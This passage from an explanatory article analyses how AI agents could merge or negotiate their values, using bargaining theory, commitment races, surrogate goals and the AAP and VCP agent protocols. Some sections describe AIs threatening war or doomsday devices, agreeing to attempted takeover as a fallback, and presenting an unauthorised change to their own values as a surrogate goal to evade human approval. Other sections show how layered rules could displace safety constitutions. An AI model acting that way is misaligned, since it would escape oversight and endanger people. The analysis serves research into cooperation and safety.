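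Independent agents could combine their objectives and train a new network on the result, which is closer to Dai's original proposal. Adikari and colleagues did this with the running robot. They learned a separate score for each teacher, then trained six controllers on different weighted sums of the scores. They rated each controller by a measure that counts the worse-off teacher's return twice as heavily as the other's. The best controller reached about 4,900, while the even parameter average comes to roughly 600 by the same formula. Picking the best of six controllers favors retraining a little, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

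## How is each side's share in the merged values decided?

Pareto optimality still leaves the AIs many deals to choose from. In the two-region example, these range from 140 paperclips and no thumbtacks, through 100 of each, to no paperclips and 140 thumbtacks.

The disagreement point narrows the choice. Suppose a war would destroy 30% of output and the winner would take both regions. The winner could then make 98 units of its product instead of 140. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 0.6 × 98 = 58.8 paperclips from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 98 = 39.2 thumbtacks, so neither should accept a deal that gives it less. The thumbtack AI's best remaining deal is 116.5 thumbtacks with 58.8 paperclips, and the paperclip AI's best is 124.3 paperclips with 39.2 thumbtacks. The range between these deals is still wide, and the odds of victory don't determine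 which deal within it the AIs should choose.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement point. With P for paperclips and T for thumbtacks, that product is

(P − 58.8) × (T − 39.2)

The product is largest at 100 of each, where it equals 41.2 × 60.8, or about 2,505. Switching an eighth of region Y to paperclips would lower it to 46.2 × 48.3, or about 2,231.

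Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Each side should get the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. The paperclip AI could gain at most 124.3 − 58.8 = 65.5 before the thumbtack AI would rather fight, and the thumbtack AI could gain at most 116.5 − 39.2 = 77.3. The rule picks the best deal for which

(P − 58.8) / 65.5 = (T − 39.2) / 77.3

This comes to about 103.3 paperclips and 91.7 thumbtacks, which gives each AI 68% of its maximum gain. The successor would use about 8% of region Y for paperclips.

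Both solutions are Pareto optimal and treat the two sides alike except for differences in their prospects. Unlike a weighted sum, neither depends on the units in which an agent reports its scores. Changing an agent's units would multiply every Nash product by the same factor, so the same deal would still have the highest product.

The two rules differ in a single axiom. Nash required that removing options nobody chose should not change the choice, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the AIs rule out any deal with fewer than 70 thumbtacks, both rules' original solutions remain available, and Nash's stays at 100 and 100. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 100.2 and 99.4, because the most the paperclip AI could get drops from 124.3 to 112.

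Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that condition with monotonicity. If new options improve what one side can get, and the most the other side could hope for stays the same, the first side should not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI get nothing if they disagree, and can choose 100 paperclips, 100 thumbtacks, 75 of each, or a lottery over these. Nash's rule picks 75 of each. If they can also choose 100 paperclips and 70 thumbtacks, any number of paperclips can go with at least as many thumbtacks as before, but Nash's rule picks the new option and the thumbtack AI loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead give each side about 76.9.

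Both conditions sound reasonable, but no rule with the other properties can satisfy both. An agent's builder has to choose one, and two builders may choose differently.

### Two fair agents that can't agree

If the paperclip AI follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and the thumbtack AI follows Nash, their proposed deals differ by 3.3 paperclips and 8.3 thumbtacks. If neither gives way, they fight. Compared with the deal each refused, the paperclip AI then loses 41.2 paperclips and the thumbtack AI loses 52.5 thumbtacks.

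Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement, meaning that agents differ over the principle for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They list two further rules, both of which require a common scale for the two agents' scores. With one paperclip worth as much as one thumbtack, the four rules give these results:

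| Rule | What it asks for | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 100 | 100 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the largest possible gains | 103.3 | 91.7 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 105.6 | 86 |
| Utilitarian | Largest total | 100 | 100 |

Even agents that name the same rule can differ over its details. Stastny and colleagues' version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula defines the paperclip AI's best hope as the highest score it could get, 140, whether or not the other side would accept it. That version gives scores of about 102.6 and 93.5.

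Their experiments used small learning agents in simple games. In one game, two players try to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, they score 4 and 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, they score 2 each. If they choose different concerts, neither scores anything. Bach gives the larger total, and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. A coin toss between the two maximises the Nash product. The researchers trained agents in pairs, then matched each one with a partner from a different training run.

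In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these strangers usually cooperated. In the lopsided games, performance fell slightly when both agents pursued the same idea of fairness and sharply when they pursued different ones. In a coin-collecting grid game, one type of agent also mistook its partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner.

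The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. An agent that noticed its partner following a different principle picked again from its own set. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. If one agent accepts either the largest total or a more equal split, and its partner accepts only the more equal split, they will end up with the more equal split. An agent's builder therefore has a reason to keep the set small, which makes coordination more likely to fail.

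Each agent also knew its partner's rewards exactly and could communicate only through its moves. Real agents could discuss which principle to use, and that might help, but they would know less about each other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that, to be firm without losing most deals, an agent offered less than it considers fair should accept with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by asking for more. If the paperclip AI insists on 103.3 paperclips and 91.7 thumbtacks, the thumbtack AI should accept slightly less than 92.5% of the time. The paperclip AI then expects just under the 100 paperclips it would get by accepting Nash's solution. The thumbtack AI still expects nearly 88 thumbtacks, far more than it would get from certain war. However, war would still break out about one time in thirteen, and both sides must believe that the refusals will really happen.

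### Why bargaining from strength rewards weapons

All of this takes the disagreement point as given, but an agent can change it. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, if the paperclip AI raised its chance of victory from 60% to 70%, its share would rise from 103.3 paperclips to 106.9, and the thumbtack AI's share would fall from 91.7 to 82.8. A weapon that achieved this would be worth up to 3.6 paperclips to the paperclip AI even if nobody fired it. The thumbtack AI has the same incentive, so both could spend resources on arms and end up with the original odds.

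An AI can also gain a larger share by making war worse for the other side. Suppose the paperclip AI builds a device that would ruin all thumbtacks in a war, whoever won. The device doesn't improve the paperclip AI's own prospects in the war, but it lowers the thumbtack AI's disagreement point to zero. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then moves to about 110.4 paperclips and 74 thumbtacks.

Nash's solution is steadier in this example only because the frontier has a corner at 100 and 100. The solution stays at that corner unless the paperclip AI's chance of victory falls below about 28% or rises above about 72%. When two agents divide something they value equally, such as money, there is no such stable range, and an agent gains fifty cents for every dollar by which it lowers the other's fallback.

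Using the odds of victory directly as merger weights, as Alexander's example seems to do, would be even worse. The successor stops making thumbtacks once the paperclip weight reaches about 0.714, so raising the paperclip AI's odds from 71% to 72% would gain it 40 paperclips if the thumbtack AI accepted the merger. But the thumbtack AI would rather fight than accept nothing.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor, a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, proposed a more threat-resistant rule in September 2022. It starts from games in which the players can pay each other. An older solution for such games, the CoCo value, splits the best joint total equally and then adjusts the split according to a contest. As Diffractor explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, each side in that contest tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, which rewards cruelty. If Alice could destroy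 $30 of Bob's wealth at no cost to herself, her CoCo value would rise by $15.

Diffractor's version changes the contest. Suppose Alice moves first, and the best reply for the pair would produce $100 in total, whereas Bob's best reply for himself would give him $41. Alice can offer Bob $41 and a cent to choose the joint optimum, and keep almost $59 for herself. Call the most she could extract in this way A, and the most Bob could extract by moving first B. Then

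Alice's share = ½ × (best joint total) + ½ × (A − B)

and Bob's share is the same with A and B swapped. This is what each would get on average if a coin toss decided who moved first. ROSE stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction.

Alice now gains nothing from her power to destroy $30. If she used it, the joint total would fall from $100 to $70 and Bob's best selfish payoff would fall from $41 to $11. She can extract only the difference between the two, which would still be $59.

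That protection covers only unconditional threats. Alice could instead threaten to ruin every reply except the one she wants, which would lower Bob's selfish payoff without lowering the joint total. Diffractor acknowledges that such threats still work, although how much the threatener can extract depends on how much it gains from the outcome it demands, and no longer on how much harm it could do. The rule also ignores what each side has already spent. If a baker's only choices are to sell a finished loaf to Alice or throw it away, the rule sets the price at about one cent. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, but it is too late for AIs that meet after building up their resources to do the same.

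Agents that can't pay each other use an imaginary currency, and the rule can then return several answers. In the two-region example it returns three: about 91.6 paperclips and 103.4 thumbtacks, 100 of each, and about 108.9 paperclips and 77.8 thumbtacks. Each is at least as good for both AIs as tossing a coin to decide which of them gets its favourite acceptable deal. But the three answers are further apart than the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are from each other, so the AIs would have more left to argue about. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over the three, with the coin toss as a better fallback than war, and repeating this until little remains in dispute, though nobody has proved that the process works.

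### The race to commit first

An agent can also get a larger share by making itself unable to accept a smaller one. If the thumbtack AI learns that the paperclip AI can no longer agree to anything below 120 paperclips, it must choose between 50 thumbtacks and a war worth 39.2, so it should take the 50. The paperclip AI then does better than under any of the rules above, provided that it committed first.

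Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this creates a race. The agents he considers choose only by expected consequences, so they don't care whether someone else's bad behaviour created their situation. Such an agent gives in to another's earlier commitment when it expects resisting to turn out worse. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, and may do so before it has thought about what the other will do.

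DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a case close to a merger. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in their demands during the delay, then discover that the demands total 120%. An escape clause, under which each AI would drop its demand if the other's proved incompatible, could prevent this conflict. But a rival that knew about the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI has a reason to leave it out.

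Greater intelligence might not solve this. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could protect itself by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and then claimed only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. A compulsory waiting period, during which either side could still withdraw, would also prevent some conflicts, but someone would have to enforce it, and the agents might then race to confirm first.

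### Making failure cheaper

The remaining proposals try to reduce the damage when demands clash, without changing the demands themselves. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who have representatives play a game on their behalf. The people don't need to agree on what is fair or predict how their representatives will play.

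One such change is to replace war with a simulated war whose result both sides honour. In the two-region example nothing would be destroyed, so the paperclip AI would expect 0.6 × 140 = 84 paperclips from a failed negotiation instead of 58.8. The thumbtack AI would expect 56 thumbtacks instead of 39.2.

However, if the AIs then applied the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from this better fallback, they would agree on 105 paperclips and 87.5 thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI would have got 91.7 thumbtacks under the threat of real war, so it has a reason to refuse the simulation. For the arrangement to be safe for both AIs, they must promise to make the same demands they would make if the war were real.

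DiGiovanni applies the same principle to two agents negotiating over the values of their successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. These demands are incompatible, so the result is doomsday. The agents could instead keep their demands but add a clause that if both have the clause and the talks fail, each may try to take over without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but both prefer that to doomsday. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this approach "renegotiation" in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024).

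*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to improve a whole game at once. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. In the paper's version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second none. The second driver would never concede without an agreement, because swerving is always better. But the drivers could agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving, then carry out a prearranged result and share the points.

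| What the drivers choose | Original scores | Scores on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

When at least one driver writes "swerve", the second driver concedes and they divide the 8 points. When both write "dare", a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance that they crash; otherwise, both swerve. Every score in the written game is halfway between the original score and 5, so the drivers face the same choice with smaller stakes. If they play it as they would the original, neither can end up worse off.

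The theory assumes that agents never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It also needs binding agreements, although *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks at agreements that the parties can check afterwards.

In the 2026 paper, the researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more frequent and larger. But a game often has several safe improvements that favour different players, and payments tended to make it harder to agree on one. The players then face the original bargaining problem again, over which improvement to adopt. This may matter less than it did originally if every candidate removes the worst outcome.

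### Surrogate goals

A single agent can also redirect threats by acquiring an extra goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. If Bob has already given his AI agent a surrogate goal, such as caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

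In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. Telling the model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a money-burning threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less likely to give in when its context shows that the threat is harmless.

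The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. So even models that are now several generations old can be made to behave this way. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the study didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

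Alice has no reason to switch unless she believes the agent cares about both threats equally. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as a main obstacle, since one side may not know how attractive the other finds each kind of threat. An agent could compensate for this doubt by making the surrogate threat slightly more effective, but it would then give in slightly more often.

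Making failed negotiations less harmful could also lead agents to demand more. An AI that expects a simulated war may demand 60% where it would have demanded 50% if the war were real. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One proposed safeguard requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. A stricter one requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse to join. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, an agent probably has to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

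Oesterheld has identified a further gap in the argument, which is that showing a safe Pareto improvement beats the agents' default way of bargaining doesn't show it beats every other change they could make. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly close this gap by proving that agents will choose to renegotiate under certain conditions. Their proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time, don't expect to be punished for taking part, and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different offers. DiGiovanni now thinks that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

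Some safety rules could block surrogate goals. If a developer forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in a crisis when it was unable to reach anyone. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. The exception would need to be narrowly defined, because an AI that wanted to change its values for another reason could describe the change as a surrogate goal.

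## How do existing agent protocols compare and combine declared values?

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule need numbers for what each agent gains from every possible deal. Software for today's agents uses much less information. Mnemom's Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP) compares two agents' value declarations to find conflicts. Creed Space's Value-Context Protocol (VCP) combines several sets of written rules for an AI model to follow. Almost everything known about either design comes from its makers, who can explain its purpose but are not a reliable source on how well it works.

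### The Alignment Card

AAP builds on the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for agents that delegate tasks to one another. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card with its name, abilities and contact details at a fixed web address. Mnemom adds a link from that card to the agent's Alignment Card. The company's example is a card for a shopping assistant.

| Part of the card | Entries in the example |
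|---|---|
| Version and agent ID | Format 0.1.0, and an identifier tied to a web domain |
| Principal | A human who has delegated authority to the agent |
| Declared values | Principal benefit, transparency, minimal data |
| Declared conflicts | Deceptive marketing, hidden fees |
| Actions allowed without asking | Search, compare, recommend |
| When to ask a human | Purchase value above 100 |
| Forbidden actions | Share credentials, subscribe to services |
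| Audit commitment | Keep decision logs for 90 days and make them searchable |

The declared values are labels with no numbers or stated order, so they give less information than a ranking, let alone a utility function. For example, if the cheapest shop requires a phone number, "principal benefit" is a reason to buy there and "minimal data" is a reason to go elsewhere, and the card doesn't show which matters more. The lists of actions are more definite, since anyone can check whether the agent took out a subscription.

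### The Value Coherence Handshake

The handshake returns a verdict, any conflicts, a score, and details of how the two agents' values align. In Mnemom's four-agent demonstration, a value that an agent doesn't declare neither raises nor lowers a pair's score, and only declared conflicts lower it. The lowest score among the six pairs is 88%.

Here are two invented cards, one for a customer's shopping agent and one for an agent that works for a shop.

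| | Shopping agent | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Declared values | Principal benefit, transparency, minimal data | Principal benefit, transparency, customer profiling |
| Declared conflicts | Hidden fees, customer profiling | None |

The shop's agent declares customer profiling, which is on the shopping agent's conflict list. The check therefore reports a conflict, and the pair's score falls. (Mnemom's package page gives no formula for the score, so the example has no percentage.) Narrowing the task might resolve the conflict, because a shopping agent that only compares prices may not need to identify the customer.

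Deleting customer profiling from the shopping agent's conflict list removes the conflict from the result and restores the score, but it doesn't change how either agent behaves. The shop still builds profiles, and the shopping agent still declares minimal data as a value. A person reading the two cards would notice the clash at once, but neither agent has declared it. The shop could get the same improvement by renaming its value from "customer profiling" to "personalised service".

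This scoring favors agents that declare few conflicts. A developer who thinks hard about what an agent can't accept will write a long conflict list, and that agent will score worse than one with an empty list. If agents start choosing partners by score, developers will have a reason to shorten their lists.

Partners are also unlikely to declare the conflicting values in Mnemom's own example. The entry for hidden fees, for instance, would catch a shop that charges them only if the shop openly endorsed the practice. The check seems most useful between honest agents whose developers share a vocabulary. It could show, before two agents start work, that one company's agent has to keep customer records and the other's has to delete them.

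Mnemom has since changed the card. Glama's *Mnemom*, a directory entry for the company's hosted service, describes a format dated 26 April 2026 with two new switches. One controls the checks on the agent's actions, and the other controls the checks on its values. Each can be set to off, record only, warn or block. Two agents might declare identical values while one company blocks violations and the other only records them, so comparing the value lists alone would miss an important difference.

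The hosted service also combines values, though it only compares those of agents with separate principals, such as different companies. When a developer submits a card, the service merges it with the policies of the platform, organisation and team above that agent. A preview shows the merged card and any conflicts before anything is saved.

### VCP's signed constitutions

Creed Space's protocol starts from a constitution, a document that sets rules for an AI model's behaviour. (The project credits five people and Anthropic's model Claude as its authors.) The issuer puts the constitution in a signed bundle. Before the text reaches the model, the receiving software checks the signature and confirms that nobody has altered the content. If the check fails, it rejects the bundle.

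A valid signature identifies who issued the content, but the content may still be dangerous. Creed Space's *VCP Specification v1.1 Amendments* therefore add a second signature, from an auditor who has reviewed the content for safety. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) similarly warns that signatures in A2A don't establish that the claims on an authentic card are "truthful or safe".

A VCP constitution has a persona, such as the cautious Sentinel or the creative Muse, an adherence level from 0 to 5, and a list of the subjects it covers. *Core concepts*, a guide on the Value Context Protocol website, also gives example rules. One, with a weight of 0.9, forbids recommending anything above the user's budget unless the user explicitly asks for premium options. Another, with a weight of 0.7, is to celebrate small wins.

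Like utility scores, these numbers need a common scale before they can be compared or used as weights in a merger. A second organisation that gives its own budget rule a weight of 0.5 may care just as much about budgets but use lower numbers throughout.

VCP also lets people disclose a limit without giving the reason for it. For example, a user's software can flag a limited budget without disclosing that the user is unemployed. That protects the user's privacy and perhaps their bargaining position. But a yes-or-no flag doesn't show how much the user would give up to stay within budget, and two agents need that kind of information to find trades like the ones between the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI.

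### An ontology of values

Rules in ordinary language are hard for software to compare because two people can express the same value in different words. Creed Space's solution is an ontology, a shared list of concepts and the relations between them. Its *UVC Value Ontology Specification* (2026) describes a planned set of about 500 value statements in seven categories: care, fairness, autonomy, truth, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The categories draw on moral psychology and several philosophical traditions.

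Every value statement has an identifier, a category and a short definition, and can also have a strength. Core values always apply, important ones generally do, and contextual ones depend on the situation. For example, `maintain_honesty` is a core value in the truth category, defined as communicating truthfully and avoiding deception. A statement can also list other values that conflict with it or support it.

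The ontology distinguishes conflicts, which make two values incompatible and block their combination, from tensions, where the values can be combined but the agent needs some way to decide when they collide. Software that follows the specification would take a list of values and return the conflicts, the tensions and some suggested resolutions. The specification defines this output but leaves developers to choose how to produce it.

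The specification's data doesn't clearly separate conflicts from tensions. It lists protecting the vulnerable as conflicting with respect for autonomy, and protecting people's feelings as conflicting with honesty, but comments beside both entries call them tensions. A program that read the entries literally could refuse to combine values that Creed Space considers compatible.

Some of the suggested resolutions are more definite than others. When autonomy clashes with protection, an agent should consider the person's capacity, the severity of the harm and whether the decision is reversible. This is reasonable advice, but two agents could follow it and reach opposite conclusions. When loyalty clashes with fairness, the ontology gives universal principles precedence over loyalty to a group.

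Creed Space illustrates this last tension with nepotism and hiring on merit. Suppose a family firm's agent wants to favour relatives, and a recruitment company's agent insists on open competition. If both adopt the suggested resolution, the family firm loses before negotiations begin. Many people would be happy with that outcome, but whoever wrote the ontology chose it without any bargain between the two principals and without regard to how much either side cares.

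### Never French, always French

VCP has four modes for composing constitutions: base, extend, override and strict. Suppose a company's constitution contains the rule "never speak French", and one of its departments later adds a constitution with the rule "always respond in French". If the modes work as their names suggest, they would produce the following results.

| Mode | What happens to the rules | Result |
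|---|---|---|
| Base | The company's rule is the foundation, and the later rule can't displace it | No French |
| Extend | The department's rule joins the company's, and both remain | An unresolved contradiction |
| Override | The department's rule replaces the company's | French |
| Strict | The software refuses to combine the two | No joint rules until someone edits one |

The details could vary between software versions. *Module 7*, a Value Context Protocol lesson for developers, advises them to test precedence, strictness and conflicts on their own examples.

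None of the modes the developer can pick produces a compromise. The company may have banned French because its head office can't check French replies, while the department may want French because it serves customers in Quebec. Both might accept French replies with an English translation attached. The composing software can't find that solution because it has the rules but not the reasons behind them.

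The modes are still useful where there is a clear chain of authority. A hospital doesn't need to bargain with one of its wards over patient confidentiality, so its rule can serve as the base. Two independent companies have no such chain, so choosing between base and override means choosing whose values win, and they would have to negotiate over the mode first. Strict mode gives each side a veto, so they don't have to pick a winner.

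### Can a session's rules override safety rules?

The order of the constitutions matters as well as the mode. *Module 7* describes a simple function that puts several verified constitutions into one text for the model. The function lists them by layer and marks higher layers as taking precedence. It leaves checking for contradictions to a separate tool called the Composer.

If a developer put the constitution for a single session on a higher layer than a safety constitution, this text would instruct the model to prefer the session's rules. Checking signatures wouldn't prevent that, since both documents could be authentic. The developer can reverse the order so that safety takes precedence, but the protection still depends on the model following the precedence note in its instructions.

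A draft part of VCP uses hooks to protect safety rules more firmly. Hooks are checks that run in the software around the model, so the model can't skip them. Value Context Protocol describes the draft's hard constitutional hooks, which can block or redact text. They run before the hooks that respond to the situation or the user's mood, and the later hooks can't override them.

However, situational hooks offer a way around this, because they can turn hard rules on or off. The guide's example is a set of family-safe rules that switches on when children are present. If a child is present but an application wrongly reports that the user is alone, the rules stay off, and the child is as unprotected as if a later rule had overridden them. The draft bars situational hooks from reading personal state, so the user's mood can't turn the rules off.

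None of VCP's software kits implements the three-tier scheme yet. For now, a developer who wants a safety rule to hold in every session would do better to enforce it outside the model, with no setting that turns it on or off depending on the situation. *Module 7* includes sample code for this kind of gatekeeper, which rejects a forbidden request before the model receives it.

### Putting the rules to a vote

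An optional VCP extension lets several stakeholders vote on a constitution. Two systems check whether they both support the extension through what Creed Space calls a capability handshake, which compares their software features, not their values.

The extension uses the Schulze method, in which voters rank the options and the software compares every pair of options. For example, nine departments might vote on three rules: never use French, always use French, or reply in the customer's language.

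| Number of departments | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never French | Customer's language | Always French |
| 3 | Customer's language | Always French | Never French |
| 2 | Always French | Never French | Customer's language |

"Never French" beats "customer's language" by 6 votes to 3. "Customer's language" beats "always French" by 7 to 2. But "always French" beats "never French" by 5 to 4, so every option loses to another.

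The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from "never French" to "always French" through "customer's language" has wins of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6. The direct victory in the opposite direction has a strength of only 5, so "never French" ranks above "always French". "Never French" also ranks above "customer's language", because its direct win of 6 is stronger than the chain back through "always French", which has a strength of 5, and so it wins overall.

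If "customer's language" had never been on the ballot, "always French" would have won by 5 to 4. Including a losing option changed the winner, although no department changed its mind about the other two. This failure, which one of Arrow's conditions rules out, gives power to whoever draws up the list of options.

When two agents vote, the Schulze method can only confirm comparisons on which they already agree. If the company ranks "never French" first and "always French" last, and the department ranks them the other way round, the vote on that pair is 1-1. "Customer's language" also ties with each of the others, even though both sides rank it second and might gladly settle for it. To break the ties, the agents would need extra voters, unequal votes, or information about how strongly each side feels.

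### How this differs from a merger

The example of the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI shows how far both protocols are from merging values. Suppose each AI publishes an Alignment Card with its favourite product as its only value and no declared conflicts. With silence counted as neutral, nothing would lower their score, even though they want the same two regions. If each then added the other's product to its conflict list, the check would report conflicts, and the AIs' developers might call off the partnership, even though a deal exists that gives them 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. The check doesn't measure how much is in dispute or how much the agents could gain by cooperating.

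VCP would handle the same pair differently. If one constitution required using both regions for paperclips and the other required using both for thumbtacks, override mode would produce 140 units of one product and none of the other. VCP selects among existing rules, so it cannot calculate the arrangement that yields 100 of each, as a weighted sum does. Someone would have to write a new rule that uses each region for the product it suits.

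Agents can cooperate without a shared set of values. In Value Context Protocol's *Relay*, a scripted demonstration, one fictional agent screens suppliers under strict sanctions rules and another approves purchases under budget rules. Each agent keeps its own constitution when the work passes from one to the other. In an arrangement like this, a purchase may have to satisfy both sets of rules in turn, so either agent can block it and neither takes on the other's goals.

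Both protocols are also reversible. VCP supplies a model with rules that a developer can later remove. This suits a company lending its agent to a project for a week better than a permanent merger would, but it gives much less protection against a partner who drops the rules when they become inconvenient.

### When matching labels hide different concepts

The AI researcher Alex Ray divides communicating values into two parts, transmitting an ontology and assigning values to the things in it. The receiving agent needs to know which concepts the sender uses before it can understand what the sender wants. If two agents skip the first part, they may agree on the wording of their values and still want different things because they understand the words differently.

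In the invented example above, the shopping agent and the shop's agent both declare "principal benefit", so a program that compares labels would find an exact match. But serving their principals puts the agents in conflict, because the shopping agent's principal is the customer, who wants a low price, and the other agent's principal is the shop, which wants a high one.

A program that looks for matching labels could also miss agreement between agents. For example, one agent might declare "minimal data" and another "privacy by default", even though the rules behind the two names are almost identical.

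Numbers can also be ambiguous. Mnemom's example card requires the agent to ask a human about purchases above 100 but doesn't name a currency. If a partner agent read the figure as yen when the developer meant dollars, the two agents would apply very different limits, each consistent with its own reading of the card.

Agents can already misunderstand messages that follow every formatting rule. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes A2A exchanges that are valid but ambiguous, in which the agents need to clarify what they mean and update their shared context before starting the task.

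*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) traces the trouble to storing values as plain text. Developers tell a model to be helpful, harmless and honest without defining what helpfulness involves or how it relates to harm. Legal systems also use short principles, but they supplement them with precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to particular roles. Without these, the meaning of a value can drift, especially when an AI reasons its way into situations that the value's author never considered.

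Shared definitions help with part of this. *Mnemom*, a registry entry from June 2026, describes a catalogue of about 25 values, each with its own definition, from which developers can build Alignment Cards. VCP's ontology is much larger. If two agents both use `maintain_honesty`, they at least share the same written definition.

A one-sentence definition, which VCP limits to 256 characters, still leaves room for agents to interpret a value differently. For example, the definition of avoiding deception fits two views of whether a shop's agent must mention that a rival sells the same shoes for less. The shopping agent might think it must, while the shop's agent might think it has been honest as long as it says nothing false.

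Values can also change meaning when translated between moral traditions. Creed Space's table of equivalents pairs honesty with the Confucian *xin* and justice with *yi*. But *xin* has as much to do with keeping one's word as with telling the truth, and *yi* is closer to doing what is right or fitting than to treating people equally. An agent can use the pairs to find related values, but it can't swap one value for the other and expect the same decisions.

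Agents could reduce these misunderstandings by comparing how they would decide concrete cases as well as comparing their labels. The shopping agent could ask whether "transparency" means disclosing a sales commission, mentioning a cheaper rival, or revealing the shop's costs. If the shop's agent answered yes, no and no, the shopping agent would learn more than it could from the matching label. No list can cover every case, and the answers might be wrong, but disagreements would at least come up before the agents committed to anything.

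### Adoption and testing

Neither protocol shows signs of wide use. In February 2026, ecosyste.ms' *@mnemom/agent-alignment-protocol* recorded twelve versions of one AAP package in the four weeks since its first release, so development was fast. In March, however, the protocol's GitHub page had only six stars, which is very few for a protocol meant to connect agents across many organisations. Stars are only a rough sign of developers' interest, not a measure of use, and companies may run software without advertising it.

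VCP is further along as a product. Value Context Protocol's *Getting started* dates version 4.2.0 of its software kit to 3 September 2026, and developers can install it from the standard package registries for three programming languages. The project says its evidence that the software conforms to the specification comes from its own programme and is "not independent interoperability testing". Value Context Protocol's *Release boundaries* describes the interactive demonstrations as illustrative scenarios and does not claim that outside companies have adopted the protocol.

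One of those demonstrations comes close to a value handshake. In Value Context Protocol's *Pick a story*, a solar cooperative sends three AI agents into an energy market, and one of them bids against rivals. All three put the cooperative's sustainability values ahead of profit. But they serve the same principal, so they never have to reconcile their values with one another, and the rivals remain competitors.

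Independent tests of both protocols could be simple. For VCP, two teams could work separately to build the composing software from the specification, then run the French example through both versions. If the results differed, two agents could follow the protocol correctly and still end up with different joint value sets. For AAP, researchers could have many pairs of agents carry out real tasks and check whether high-scoring pairs had fewer disputes than low-scoring ones. Until someone does this, a score of 88% gives a developer no basis for predicting how well two agents will work together.

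## What happens when AI systems negotiate over values in experiments?

VCP can't find a compromise between "never French" and "always French", but years earlier researchers had built agents that could rewrite a disputed rule until both sides accepted it. These agents have explicit values and negotiate over norms, which are formal rules about what a party must, must not or may do. More recent experiments use language models that argue in ordinary prose.

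### Rewriting a rule until both sides accept it

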